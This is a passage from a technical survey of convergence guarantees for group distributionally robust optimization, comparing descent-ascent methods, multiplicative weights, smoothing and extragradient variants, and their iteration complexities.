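Zhu and colleagues nevertheless proved that unmodified SGDA converges in expectation under heavy-tailed noise. They assume only that the noise has a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2, so its variance can be infinite. They also measure the average length of the gradient instead of its squared length, which could have an infinite expectation after a single step. The timescale ratio remains of order κ², but the number of gradient evaluations rises to order κ^(3p/(2(p − 1)))ε^(−2p/(p − 1)), which is κ³ε⁻⁴ for p = 2 and κ^4.5 ε⁻⁶ for p = 1.5. For p = 1.5, they report that Ha's clipped method needs κ⁵ε⁻⁵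 evaluations. The two findings about unmodified SGDA are compatible because a bound on the average allows occasional very bad runs.

### A guarantee on the loss for a single neuron

All these results guarantee a small gradient, but a model with a small gradient can still have a high loss. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a guarantee on the loss itself for a single neuron, a non-convex model that predicts a number y from inputs x as s(θ·x), where s is a known activation function such as ReLU (zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones). The groups have squared losses, and the adversary's objective includes a penalty of strength ν on the KL or χ² divergence of the group weights from equal weights. The labels can contain arbitrary errors, so there may be no neuron that fits them.

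The inputs in every group must satisfy two conditions. First, large values must be exponentially rare in every direction. Second, the inputs that clearly activate the neuron must still vary in every direction, whatever θ is. The second condition ensures that the training data contain enough information about all of θ, since ReLU outputs zero for inputs that do not activate the neuron.

Let θ* minimize the penalized objective, and let OPT be the highest group loss at θ*. With high probability, the algorithm returns a model θ̂ with

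‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ C·OPT + ε,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the number of groups, the number of inputs or the penalty. Cao and colleagues use this to bound the loss of θ̂ under the worst-case weights for θ*. It also limits the worst-group loss of θ̂. The squared error of θ̂ on any example is at most twice that of θ* plus twice the squared difference between their predictions. In every group, the average squared difference is at most a constant times ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², so no group's loss can exceed a constant multiple of OPT + ε.

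If some neuron predicts every group well, the method finds one that also does well on every group, but the guarantee is weak when OPT is large. No polynomial-time algorithm is expected to reduce the constant factor C to 1 in this setting, even with one group.

The proof replaces convexity with a lower bound on the group losses that is specific to this model. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs d/ε² examples from each group, where d is the number of inputs, and a number of iterations of order

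min{log(1/ε)/√ν, √m/ε}.

For four groups and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 at ν = 0.01, ignoring constants, and it never exceeds 200 however small the penalty is. The guarantee holds even for ν = 0. The general bounds, by contrast, grow without limit as the penalty shrinks.

Unlike standard SGDA, however, the algorithm draws a fixed sample at the start and uses all of it at every iteration. It also extrapolates the group weights from their recent changes before updating the model. The result therefore does not show that mini-batch training with multiplicative weights would find an equally good neuron.

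## Proofs for non-convex losses when the group weights are unregularized

Without a penalty on the weights, the objective F(θ, q) = Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) has no curvature in q, so κ is infinite and the bounds for regularized weights give no guarantee. Their proof tracks the distance between the current weights and the best weights, which with the penalty move at most κ times as far as the model. Without it, if the losses are 1 + θ and 1 − θ, a model step from θ = 0.001 to θ = −0.001 moves the best weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and any smaller step across zero does the same. After such a jump, the model's gradient under the old weights can be badly wrong. At θ = −0.001, the old weights (1, 0) give a slope of 1, while the slope of Φ is −1.

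The adversary's shortfall, a = Φ(θ) − F(θ, q), changes much more gradually. In the same example, the weights (1, 0) have a shortfall of 0 at θ = 0.001 and of only 0.002 at θ = −0.001. If no group loss has a gradient longer than G, the shortfall of fixed weights changes by at most 2G times the distance the model moves. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) built a convergence proof on this property in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, and Lin and colleagues simplified the proof in their 2025 paper. The proof first shows that the model makes progress if the average shortfall is small, and then that the average shortfall stays small if the model moves slowly.

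### Progress on the Moreau envelope

A model step can raise the worst-group loss Φ even when the shortfall is small. Suppose θ = 0.001 and all the weight is on group 2, whose loss is 1 − θ, so the shortfall is 0.002. A step with η_θ = 0.01 moves θ to 0.011 and raises Φ from 1.001 to 1.011. The Moreau envelope with λ = ½, which is 1 + θ² near zero, rises by only 0.00012. The envelope is therefore a better measure of progress than Φ.

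For general losses with smoothness constant ℓ, the proof uses λ = 1/(2ℓ). Let θ̂_t be the point w that minimizes Φ(w) + ℓ‖w − θ_t‖². The envelope's gradient at θ_t is then 2ℓ(θ_t − θ̂_t). Let g_t be the gradient with respect to θ at (θ_t, q_t), ignoring noise for now.

1. The envelope at θ_{t+1} is a minimum over all w, so trying w = θ̂_t gives an upper bound: Φ_λ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(θ̂_t) + ℓ‖θ̂_t − θ_{t+1}‖².
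2. Substituting θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_θg_t and expanding the square turns the right-hand side into at most Φ_λ(θ_t) + 2η_θℓ g_t·(θ̂_t − θ_t) + η_θ²ℓG².
3. Because F is smooth in θ, g_t·(θ̂_t − θ_t) ≤ F(θ̂_t, q_t) − F(θ_t, q_t) + (ℓ/2)‖θ̂_t − θ_t‖².
4. By the definitions of Φ and θ̂_t, F(θ̂_t, q_t) ≤ Φ(θ̂_t) ≤ Φ(θ_t) − ℓ‖θ̂_t − θ_t‖².

Combining the four steps gives

Φ_λ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Φ_λ(θ_t) − (η_θ/4)‖∇Φ_λ(θ_t)‖² + 2η_θℓa_t + η_θ²ℓG².

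The best weights do not appear in this inequality, so it holds even if they jump. In the numerical example, with ℓ = 1, the last two terms allow a rise of 0.00014, slightly more than the actual rise of 0.00012.

Let Φ start at most Δ above its minimum, and let ā be the average shortfall over T steps. Adding up the inequality shows that the average of ‖∇Φ_λ(θ_t)‖² is at most

4Δ/(η_θT) + 8ℓā + 4η_θℓG².

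An envelope gradient of length ε therefore requires an average shortfall of order ε²/ℓ. The squared ε is one reason the final result contains high powers of 1/ε.

### Blocks in which the model barely moves

The convex proof compared the adversary with one fixed weighting over the whole run, which is too weak a comparison here. In the game F = sθ, where θ and the weights cycle, every fixed weighting gives an average loss near zero over a full cycle, so the adversary's regret is small. But its shortfall from the best weighting for the current θ, |θ| − sθ, is large for much of each cycle.

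Lin and colleagues instead divide the run into blocks of B steps and use a different fixed weighting in each. The blocks exist only in the proof and don't change the algorithm. For a block that starts at step s, the comparison weighting q is the best one for θ_s. A projected ascent step of size 1/ℓ with exact gradients satisfies

F(θ_t, q) − F(θ_t, q_{t+1}) ≤ (ℓ/2)(‖q − q_t‖² − ‖q − q_{t+1}‖²).

When the steps of a block are added up, all the distances cancel except the first and the last. The total is at most ℓD²/2, where D is again the diameter of the set of weights. Meanwhile, the model has moved at most η_θG(t − s) from the start of the block, so the comparison weighting falls short of the current best one by at most 2η_θG²(t − s). Averaging over all blocks gives

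ā ≤ η_θG²(B + 1) + ℓD²/(2B) + a_0/T.

Longer blocks give the adversary more time to approach the comparison weighting, but also make that weighting more out of date. The two effects balance when B is about (D/G)√(ℓ/η_θ), and the average shortfall is then of order GD√(ℓη_θ).

### Theorem 4.6

The exponents follow from these two bounds. With exact gradients, ℓGD√(ℓη_θ) must be of order ε², so η_θ must be of order ε⁴/(ℓ³G²D²). Reducing the term 4Δ/(η_θT) to order ε² then takes on the order of Δ/(η_θε²) steps, which is of order ε⁻⁶.

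With noisy gradients and a batch of one, the bound on the shortfall becomes

ā ≤ η_θ(B + 1)(G² + σ²) + D²/(2Bη_q) + η_qσ² + a_0/T.

The new term η_qσ² must be of order ε²/ℓ, so the group weights need a smaller step size, with η_q of order ε². Slower weights need longer blocks, and η_θ must shrink by another factor of ε² to keep the model nearly fixed during each block. This makes η_θ of order ε⁶ and the number of steps of order ε⁻⁸.

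Theorem 4.6 of Lin and colleagues gives the step sizes for simultaneous updates with projected Euclidean ascent. For exact gradients, they are

η_θ = min{ε²/(80ℓG²), ε⁴/(4096ℓ³G²D²)} and η_q = 1/ℓ.

For noisy gradients with a batch of one, they are

η_θ = min{ε²/(80ℓ(G² + σ²)), ε⁴/(8192ℓ³(G² + σ²)D²), ε⁶/(131072ℓ³(G² + σ²)D²σ²)} and η_q = min{1/(2ℓ), ε²/(32ℓσ²)}.

The table gives the orders for small ε and the values for ε = 0.1 with ℓ = G = σ = Δ = 1 and D = √2. The step counts include the constants from the proof.

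| | Exact gradients | At ε = 0.1 | Batch of one | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η_q | constant | 1 | ε² | 0.0003 |
| η_θ | ε⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | ε⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Timescale ratio | ε⁻⁴ | 82 million | ε⁻⁴ | 164 million |
| Steps | ε⁻⁶ | 66 billion | ε⁻⁸ | 840 trillion |
| Effect of halving ε on the steps | × 64 | | × 256 | |

The remark after the theorem gives the order of η_q/η_θ as ε⁴, but the stated step sizes make it ε⁻⁴. With exact gradients and ε = 0.1, each block has about 6,400 steps, and the model moves by less than 0.0001 over the block.

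These numbers are far beyond any real training run. With the same constants, the 1.4 million example gradients of a standard Waterbirds run would guarantee only ε = 1.25, which is no guarantee at all because the norm of the envelope's gradient never exceeds G = 1. Larger batches reduce the number of steps but hardly reduce the total number of gradient evaluations. Averaging over M examples divides σ² by M, which allows both step sizes to grow by a factor of M. This continues until η_q reaches its limit of 1/(2ℓ) at a batch size of 16σ²/ε².

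The theorem also assumes that the gradient of every group loss has norm at most G for all θ, which the result for regularized weights did not require. Even the squared error of a linear model violates this assumption, because its gradient grows with θ. Restricting θ to a bounded region would help, but the theorem is about unconstrained models.

### Exact losses allow a faster adversary

Li and colleagues prove that the ε⁻⁶ rate is tight for two-timescale descent-ascent on smooth problems with a concave adversary. That class includes objectives that curve in q, where a large ascent step can overshoot. F is linear in q, so with exact gradients the inequality for one ascent step holds for any η_q, with 1/η_q in place of ℓ:

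F(θ_t, q) − F(θ_t, q_{t+1}) ≤ (‖q − q_t‖² − ‖q − q_{t+1}‖²)/(2η_q).

We can therefore use blocks of a single step and set η_q = D²/(2η_θG²). The average shortfall is then at most about 3η_θG², so η_θ only has to be of order ε² and the number of steps falls to order ε⁻⁴. In the example with ε = 0.1, training takes about 4.5 million steps instead of 66 billion. The timescale ratio is still of order ε⁻⁴, but both step sizes are larger by a factor of order ε⁻².

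The ascent step size in this example is about 5,600, which is large enough to put all the weight on the worst group at every iteration unless another group's loss is within 0.0004 of the highest. This is close to the earlier group DRO algorithm that always picked the worst group, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. With mini-batches, such an adversary would respond to noise in the loss estimates. Small batches therefore require the slow adversary in Theorem 4.6, at least for group DRO.

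### Why the convex rate is so much better

For convex losses, the number of examples grows as ε⁻², so halving ε requires 4 times as many examples, compared with 256 times as many for non-convex losses. But the two results define ε differently, as the worst-group gap in the convex case and the length of the envelope's gradient in the non-convex case.

A model with a small worst-group gap can have a larger envelope gradient. By the definition of θ̂, ℓ‖θ̂ − θ‖² is at most the worst-group gap at θ. A gap of e therefore guarantees only that the envelope's gradient has norm at most 2√(ℓe). For example, if Φ(θ) = 1 + θ²/2 and ℓ = 1, the model θ = 0.1 has a gap of 0.005 but an envelope gradient of 0.067.

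To guarantee a gradient of length ε through this bound, the convex method must reach a gap of ε²/(4ℓ), which takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ examples. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 this is 10,000 examples for convex losses, compared with 100 million for non-convex ones. This difference remains because, with convex losses, the adversary only needs low regret against one fixed weighting, whereas with non-convex losses it needs a small average shortfall against weights that change during the run. A timescale ratio that doesn't depend on ε is enough in the convex case.

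### The guarantee is for a random model from the run

As with regularized weights, the bound is on an average over the run, so the method returns a random iterate and the last iterate has no guarantee. If the average squared norm of the envelope's gradient is at most ε² in expectation, the gradient norm at the returned model exceeds 2ε with probability at most ¼. Lin and colleagues note that practitioners usually return a model from the point where the learning curve flattens out, rather than a random one. Checking whether a particular model is nearly stationary would require at least approximately solving the minimization problem that defines θ̂.

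There is no guarantee for the weights either. In the two-group example with downward curvature, projected ascent makes them oscillate across the simplex forever, while θ stays within about 1/√(2ρ) of the local minimum at timescale ratio ρ. Near that minimum, θ is ε-stationary whenever |θ| ≤ ε/(2ℓ), so a ratio of 2ℓ²/ε² is enough. This is about 570 for a = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The theorem, which has to cover much harder problems, uses a ratio of over 200 million.

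For convex problems, Lin and colleagues suggest running the method twice if both θ and q matter. The first run updates the adversary much faster than the model and returns θ. The second updates the model much faster than the adversary and returns q.

### Losses with kinks

Theorem 4.6 requires smooth losses. Lin and colleagues allow kinks in their Theorem 5.6, provided that F is weakly convex in θ and its slopes are bounded in both variables. Both step sizes then have the same orders as in the noisy smooth case, and the number of gradient evaluations is of order ε⁻⁸ with or without noise. Exact gradients no longer improve the exponent because, if F may also have kinks in q, even an exact ascent step causes an error proportional to η_q.

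This is too pessimistic for group DRO, where kinks in the losses make F non-smooth only in θ. *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems* (Boţ and Böhm, 2020) assumes weak convexity and bounded slopes in θ, and smoothness in q, which holds automatically because F is linear in q. It proves rates of ε⁻⁶ with exact gradients and ε⁻⁸ with noisy ones, the same as for smooth losses.

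Lin and colleagues mention ReLU networks as a reason to study kinks, but the losses of these networks are not always weakly convex. Weak convexity allows kinks where the slope jumps up, as in |θ|, but not kinks where it jumps down. Suppose a single neuron predicts max(0, θ) and the correct answer is 1. Its squared error is 1 for negative θ and (θ − 1)² for positive θ, so the slope drops from 0 to −2 at θ = 0. Adding a quadratic cannot remove this drop, because the slope of a quadratic changes continuously. The absolute error of a network with smooth activations is a better example of a weakly convex loss with kinks, at least while the network's parameters stay in a bounded region.

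A quadratic penalty of strength μ on the weights also helps when the loss has kinks. For this case, Lin and colleagues obtain a complexity of order 1/(με⁶) up to logarithmic factors, again with or without noise. Here the blocks are part of the algorithm, because the ascent step size goes through 1/μ, 1/(2μ), 1/(3μ) and so on within each block and returns to 1/μ at the start of the next. The penalty leaves the problem almost unchanged when μ is of order ε², but the complexity is then back to roughly ε⁻⁸.

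### Alternating updates

Boţ and Böhm analyze alternating updates in which the model moves first. One of their applications is minimizing a classifier's highest class loss, which they write as a game over the simplex, as in group DRO. Alternating updates cycle on f = xy, but this does not contradict their result, which covers only the model and uses two timescales.

Group DRO usually updates the weights first, but this only changes where the sequence starts, since in both orders each update uses the latest value of the other variable. A bigger difference is that Boţ and Böhm assume unbiased gradient estimates, while the five-step algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues uses the same example for the weight and model steps, which biases the model's gradient by an amount of order η_q.

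The proof still works with this bias. A bias of length b adds at most η_θb‖∇Φ_λ(θ_t)‖ to the progress inequality, where the progress term is (η_θ/4)‖∇Φ_λ(θ_t)‖². The bias can therefore cancel the progress only when the gradient norm is at most 4b. With η_q of order ε², this threshold is well below the target ε once ε is small.

*A Unified Single-loop Alternating Gradient Projection Algorithm* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a rate of ε⁻⁴ for alternating updates with exact gradients, but Li and colleagues explain that this rate is for game stationarity. They describe the method as descent-ascent on an objective with a small quadratic penalty on the maximizing variable, and show that the apparent large improvement does not carry over to optimization stationarity, which requires order ε⁻⁶ iterations.

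Both exponents follow from the exact-gradient bound for regularized weights, κ²/ε². For game stationarity, the penalty may change the gradient in q by order ε, so μ can be of order ε and κ of order 1/ε, which gives ε⁻⁴. For optimization stationarity, the penalty must not change the gradient of the envelope by more than order ε. Changing the objective by μ can change that gradient by order √(ℓμ), so μ must be of order ε². Then κ is of order ε⁻² and the bound becomes ε⁻⁶. With noisy gradients, the same substitution in the large-batch bound κ³/ε⁴ gives ε⁻¹⁰, so the direct proof without a penalty is better.

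### What multiplicative weights change

All the results so far use Euclidean steps for the weights, while standard group DRO uses multiplicative ones. The first half of the proof still works because it doesn't depend on how the weights are updated. In the second half, the KL divergence KL(q‖q_t) replaces ½‖q − q_t‖², which causes a problem.

The comparison weighting usually puts all its weight on a single group g, so its KL divergence from the current weights is ln(1/q_g). In the convex proof this was at most ln m, because the only comparison began at equal weights. Here, each block begins at the previous block's final weights. If a group's loss has been 0.5 below the highest loss for 1,000 steps with η_q = 0.1, its weight is about exp(−50) times that of the worst group. If that group then becomes the worst, the next block starts with a divergence of about 50, or about 500 after 10,000 such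 steps. The squared Euclidean distance, by contrast, is at most 2.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* contains a convergence theorem for alternating multiplicative updates with non-convex losses. Its appendix follows the block proof to show that the algorithm reaches an ε-stationary point in order ε⁻⁶ iterations. The theorem covers exact gradients, computed from all the training data at every step, and assumes that every weight stays above some δ > 0 throughout the run. The divergence is then at most ln(1/δ), which replaces D² in the bound. The appendix justifies the assumption by noting that the iterates stay in the interior of the simplex. That makes each divergence finite but does not give one bound for the whole run, and the algorithm does nothing to keep the weights above δ.

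The theorem also needs the penalty γ on changing the data to exceed the smoothness constant of the loss with respect to the data. This condition comes from the part of the method that protects against uncertainty within each group. The paper's experiment reports its main results for γ = 10⁻⁴, which the theorem would cover only if the loss were almost linear in the data. Ordinary group DRO doesn't include this protection, so only the assumption about δ matters for it.

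That assumption can fail, as the two-group example with an outward spiral shows. Recall that V = ρθ²/2 + ln cosh u never decreases there in the small-step limit, where u is half the logarithm of q_1/q_2. Once θ has swung out to a distance r from the minimum, V is at least ρr²/2. When θ next passes zero, |u| must therefore be at least ρr²/2, and the smaller weight is at most exp(−ρr²). A lower limit of δ can hold only if ρr² ≤ ln(1/δ). The theorem's step sizes make the timescale ratio

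ρ = 4096ℓ²G² ln(1/δ)/ε⁴,

so r would have to stay below ε²/(64ℓG). But the spiral keeps growing, so it eventually passes this size. Choosing a smaller δ does not help, because ρ increases in proportion to ln(1/δ). (Changing the losses far from zero, to give Φ a minimum, does not affect this argument.)

Other work on mirror ascent, the family of methods that includes multiplicative weights, does not settle the question. According to Lin and colleagues, Rafique and colleagues proved in 2018 that a stochastic mirror descent method with nested loops needs order ε⁻⁶ noisy evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this result requires the objective to be linear in the maximizing variable, as it is in group DRO. In 2025 they added that the maximizing variable must be unconstrained, which would exclude the simplex. They also cite Huang and colleagues' 2021 mirror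 descent-ascent methods for problems whose non-smooth regularization terms have an easily computed proximal step.

### Mixing the weights with equal weights

A small change to the update guarantees a lower limit on the weights. After each multiplicative step, replace the new weights q̃ with

q_{t+1} = (1 − α)q̃ + α/m,

where α is a small number and the last term applies to every group. No weight can then fall below α/m, so the divergence at the start of a block is at most ln(m/α). Some methods for training language models also mix in equal weights.

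The next weight update has to start from the mixed weights. If the algorithm used them only for the model step and kept updating the unmixed weights, those weights could still approach zero and the original problem would return.

Mixing weakens the bound because it undoes part of each ascent step. Since q_{t+1} is at least (1 − α)q̃ in every entry, mixing raises the divergence from any comparison weighting by at most ln(1/(1 − α)), which is at most 2α when α ≤ ½. The proof divides divergences by η_q, so mixing adds at most 2α/η_q to the average shortfall.

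The bias is α/η_q rather than α because the mixing acts at every step. If a group's loss is c below the highest, its weight shrinks by a fraction of about η_q c per step and gains α/m from the mixing. The weight settles near α/(m η_q c), which lowers the weighted loss by α/(m η_q). The total reduction over all groups is at most α/η_q.

We can now repeat the block argument for simultaneous updates that draw one example from a uniformly chosen group. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, example gradients have length at most G, and mη_q ≤ 1. The average shortfall is then at most

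√m G²η_θB + ln(m/α)/(η_qB) + 2α/η_q + mη_q,

apart from terms that vanish as the run gets longer. The four terms come from the movement of the model within a block, the divergence at the start of each block, the mixing and the noise. The proof does not need the ghost iterate from the convex case, because the comparison weighting for each block is fixed before the method draws any of that block's examples.

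Each term has to be of order ε²/ℓ. This gives η_q = ε²/(mℓ) and α = ε⁴/(mℓ²), and the number of steps is of order

m^(3/2)ℓ³G²Δ ln(m/α)/ε⁸.

So multiplicative weights with mixing have the same rate as Theorem 4.6, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is for the original Φ because the shortfall in the proof includes the effect of mixing. The noise in the weight step contributes a factor of m, whereas a Euclidean analysis of the same estimates would give m². With exact gradients, mixing also restores the ε⁻⁶ rate up to a logarithmic factor.

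For four groups, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, these formulas give η_q = 0.0025 and α = 0.000025, so ln(m/α) is about 12. Halving ε raises this logarithm only to about 15. An entropy bonus also keeps the weights away from zero, but much less effectively for the same bias. Keeping τ ln m at or below ε² = 0.01 requires τ to be at most about 0.007. With losses between 0 and 1 and τ at that maximum, the bonus guarantees only that ln(1/q_g) stays below about 140, and this bound grows like ε⁻² as ε shrinks.

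In the spiral example, mixing limits the weights much as the boundary of the simplex does for Euclidean ascent. The logarithm of the weight ratio cannot exceed ln(2/α), so the adversary has only a limited amount of past growth to undo when θ changes sign. For large ρ, θ oscillates within about √(ln(2/α)/ρ) of the minimum. With α = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 5,000, this distance is 0.05, compared with 0.01 for projected ascent. The five-step algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues does not include mixing, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

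## Modified single-loop and nested methods with faster rates

Mixing the group weights with uniform weights gives multiplicative updates a convergence guarantee, but they still need on the order of ε⁻⁸ gradient evaluations. Li and colleagues attribute the slow rate of two-timescale updates to jumps in the slope of Φ, which make the method behave like an inexact subgradient method and require tiny model steps. Faster methods change the updates so that larger steps are safe.

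### Smoothing with a moving centre

Smoothing adds a quadratic pull towards a centre c, which is a second copy of the model's parameters that slowly follows θ. The updates use F(θ, q) + (r/2)‖θ − c‖² instead of F. With exact gradients, one iteration of Smoothed GDA is

θ⁺ = θ − η_θ[∇_θF(θ, q) + r(θ − c)],

q⁺ = Π(q + η_q L(θ⁺)),

c⁺ = c + β(θ⁺ − c),

where L(θ) is the list of group losses, Π is the Euclidean projection onto the simplex and β is a small number. The centre is thus a moving average of past models.

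If r exceeds ℓ, the pull outweighs any downward curvature in the losses, so the game is convex in θ for a fixed centre c, and a unique model minimizes Φ(θ) + (r/2)‖θ − c‖². The minimum value is the Moreau envelope of Φ at c. When θ is close to that model, the centre's update is approximately a gradient step on the envelope, which has no kinks. The steps for θ and q can therefore have a constant size of order 1/ℓ, and only the centre has to move slowly.

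The pull changes the outcome in the two-group example with losses θ − aθ²/2 and −θ − aθ²/2, where multiplicative weights spiral outwards at every timescale ratio ρ. Let b = β/η_θ. Near the solution, the updates in continuous time become

θ′ = (a − r)θ − u + rc, u′ = ρθ and c′ = b(θ − c).

The growth rates solve λ³ + (r − a + b)λ² + (ρ − ab)λ + ρb = 0. By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, a standard test for the signs of such roots, all deviations die out exactly when r > a and

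ρ(r − a) > ab(r − a + b).

With a = 0.5, r = 2, β = 0.001 and both step sizes equal to 0.01, deviations halve roughly every 520 steps, whereas without the pull they double every 277. Unlike an entropy bonus, the pull does not move the solution, because it vanishes once the centre matches the model. This calculation covers only small deviations without noise.

For general smooth losses and exact gradients, Li and colleagues prove that Smoothed GDA reaches both optimization and game stationarity in order ε⁻⁴ iterations, compared with ε⁻⁶ for plain two-timescale updates. Each iteration lowers the envelope by about β/r times the squared length of the envelope's gradient. Since β is of order ε², the decrease is at least of order ε⁴ while the gradient's length is at least ε, so the gradient can stay that large for only about ε⁻⁴ iterations.

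### Dual perturbation and the two kinds of stationarity

Dual perturbation subtracts (μ/2)‖q‖² from the objective, so the weight step becomes

q⁺ = Π(q + η_q[L(θ⁺) − μq]).

On the simplex, ‖q‖² differs from the squared distance to equal weights only by the constant 1/m, so this is the same quadratic penalty as in the regularized problem. But here μ shrinks with the target accuracy, and the guarantees apply to the original game without the penalty.

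For game stationarity, μ can be of order ε, which makes κ = ℓ/μ of order 1/ε. Optimization stationarity requires μ of order ε² and κ of order 1/ε², because the slope of Φ can be much larger than either game residual. For example, if the losses are 1 + θ²/2 and 1 − θ²/2, with μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.03, the best weights for the penalized game are (0.545, 0.455). With these weights, the gradient in θ is 0.0027 and the losses differ by 0.0009, so both residuals of the original game are below 0.003, although the slope of Φ is 0.03.

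Without smoothing, the perturbation therefore reduces the iterations needed to reach game stationarity to ε⁻⁴, but reaching optimization stationarity still takes ε⁻⁶. Li and colleagues show that both rates are tight.

A rough calculation shows why smoothing reduces the dependence on κ from κ² to κ. Suppose r = 2ℓ and the envelope's gradient at the centre has length g. The target for θ is then g/r away from the centre, and the centre moves by about βg/r per step. The target moves at most twice as far as the centre, but the pair (θ, q) needs about κ steps to catch up, so θ lags behind its target by up to about 2κβg/r. For this lag to be a small fraction of g/r, β must be well below 1/κ. Setting β to a small constant multiple of 1/κ gives a total of order κ/ε² iterations.

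Li and colleagues combine perturbation and smoothing in Perturbed Smoothed GDA. Its rate for game stationarity is ε⁻³, better than either change achieves alone. For optimization stationarity, κ of order 1/ε² again gives ε⁻⁴, so adding perturbation does not improve the rate over smoothing alone.

Perturbation also helps when the target accuracy is not fixed in advance. If μ_t decreases to zero while tμ_t grows without limit, Perturbed Smoothed GDA has a subsequence of iterates whose limit points are exactly game-stationary. Perturbation without smoothing needs tμ_t² to grow without limit, so μ_t = t^(−2/3) works only for the combined method. No such result is known for smoothing alone, because the existing proof cannot rule out the method repeatedly returning to an unfavourable case.

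### Extragradient steps and momentum

The pair needs κ steps to catch up because the smoothed objective has curvature of order ℓ in θ but only μ in q. Momentum is the usual way to speed up progress in a nearly flat direction. In *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, Zhang, Xu and So (2026) add momentum to the weight step. Their method, MC-EGM (moving-center extragradient with momentum), combines it with smoothing, dual perturbation and extragradient steps, which use gradients from a predicted point.

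This reduces the catch-up time to about √κ steps and the total number of iterations to order √κ/ε². Substituting the two sizes of κ gives ε^(−5/2) for game stationarity and ε⁻³ for optimization stationarity. Perturbed Smoothed FOAM, a nested method from Li and colleagues, has the same exponents plus a logarithmic factor, but it must solve an inner problem before each move of the centre, while MC-EGM needs only two new gradient evaluations per iteration.

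For game stationarity, MC-EGM also computes an upper bound on the residual at every iteration and returns the pair with the lowest bound, so the guarantee applies to a specific pair rather than a random one. For optimization stationarity, it returns the centre from a random iteration.

With ℓ = Δ = 1, D = √2 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's constants give about 1.6 billion iterations for optimization stationarity, or 3.3 billion gradient evaluations. Theorem 4.6 of Lin and colleagues gives 66 billion. But group DRO has a linear adversary, and with exact losses the very fast adversary from the previous section needs only about 4.5 million steps in the same example. The very fast adversary's rate is ε⁻⁴, so MC-EGM's bound is smaller only when ε is below about 0.00014.

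### Smoothed-AGDA and SAPD+ with mini-batches

Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021) analyze Smoothed-AGDA, an alternating version of smoothing with noisy gradients, in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*. It uses the update for θ, q and c given above, with separate random samples for the model step and the weight step. Laguel and colleagues describe it as an inexact proximal point method. The exact method would solve the smoothed game for each centre, whereas Smoothed-AGDA takes a single step towards that solution before it moves the centre.

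Under the PŁ condition, Smoothed-AGDA needs on the order of κε⁻² iterations with exact gradients and κ²ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations with noisy ones, even with a batch size of one. With noisy gradients, the bound for plain alternating updates is κ⁴ε⁻⁴. At κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, smoothing lowers the bound from 100 million evaluations to 1 million.

However, the main phase finds only a game-stationary pair. Turning it into a model with a small gradient of Φ takes an extra phase, which approximately solves one smoothed game and takes up to order κ⁵ε⁻² evaluations. In this example that is 10 million, ten times as many as in the main phase. Yang and colleagues therefore state the κ²ε⁻⁴ rate only for small ε, roughly below κ^(−3/2), which is 0.03 for κ = 10 and 0.001 for κ = 100.

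Their theorem also assumes that the maximizing variable is unconstrained, so it does not cover group weights, which lie on the simplex. Without a penalty, group DRO does not satisfy the PŁ condition with a fixed constant.

SAPD+, a nested method, covers both constraints and weights without curvature. Zhang, Aybat and Gürbüzbalaban (2022), in *SAPD+*, fix a centre, run an inner method called SAPD on the smoothed game and use its averaged result to choose the next centre. Each inner step first updates the weights and then the model:

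q⁺ = Π(q + η_q[L̂ + α(L̂ − L̂_prev)]),

θ⁺ = θ − η_θ[ĝ(θ, q⁺) + r(θ − c)].

L̂ is the list of estimated group losses, L̂_prev is the list from the previous inner step, and ĝ is an estimate of the model's gradient. The term with α extrapolates the latest change in these losses. If a group's estimated loss has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 and α = 0.9, the weight step uses 1.62.

Without curvature in q, SAPD+ reaches optimization stationarity in order ε⁻⁶ evaluations with batches of constant size, compared with ε⁻⁸ for SGDA. Under strong concavity, it needs order κε⁻⁴ evaluations, and substituting κ = 1/ε² again gives ε⁻⁶. The drawback is the inner loop, whose length and parameters can depend on the target accuracy.

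### One iteration of SPDE

*Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces SPDE, which matches the rates of SAPD+ without an inner loop. SPDE is a mini-batch method related to MC-EGM. Besides θ, q and c, it stores a momentum vector v for the weights and a vector n containing what the last projection removed. Both vectors have one entry per group and start at zero.

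For a model without constraints, one iteration has five steps. Here ĝ and L̂ are the estimates from the batch drawn in the same step, h is the step size, and α and k control the momentum.

1. Draw a batch at (θ, q) and predict the next pair: θ̃ = θ − h[ĝ + 2ℓ(θ − c)] and q̃ = Π(q + h[L̂ − μq − n + v]).
2. Draw a new batch at (θ̃, q̃) and form a provisional momentum, v̄ = αv + k(L̂ − μq̃). Then move from the original pair: θ⁺ = θ − h[ĝ + 2ℓ(θ̃ − c)] and q⁺ = Π(q + h[L̂ − μq̃ + v̄]).
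3. Record the effect of the projection: n⁺ = [(q − q⁺)/h + L̂ − μq̃ + v̄]/(1 + k), with L̂ from step 2.
4. Draw a third batch at (θ⁺, q⁺) and update the momentum: v⁺ = αv + k(L̂ − μq⁺ − n⁺).
5. Move the centre: c⁺ = c + β(θ⁺ − c).

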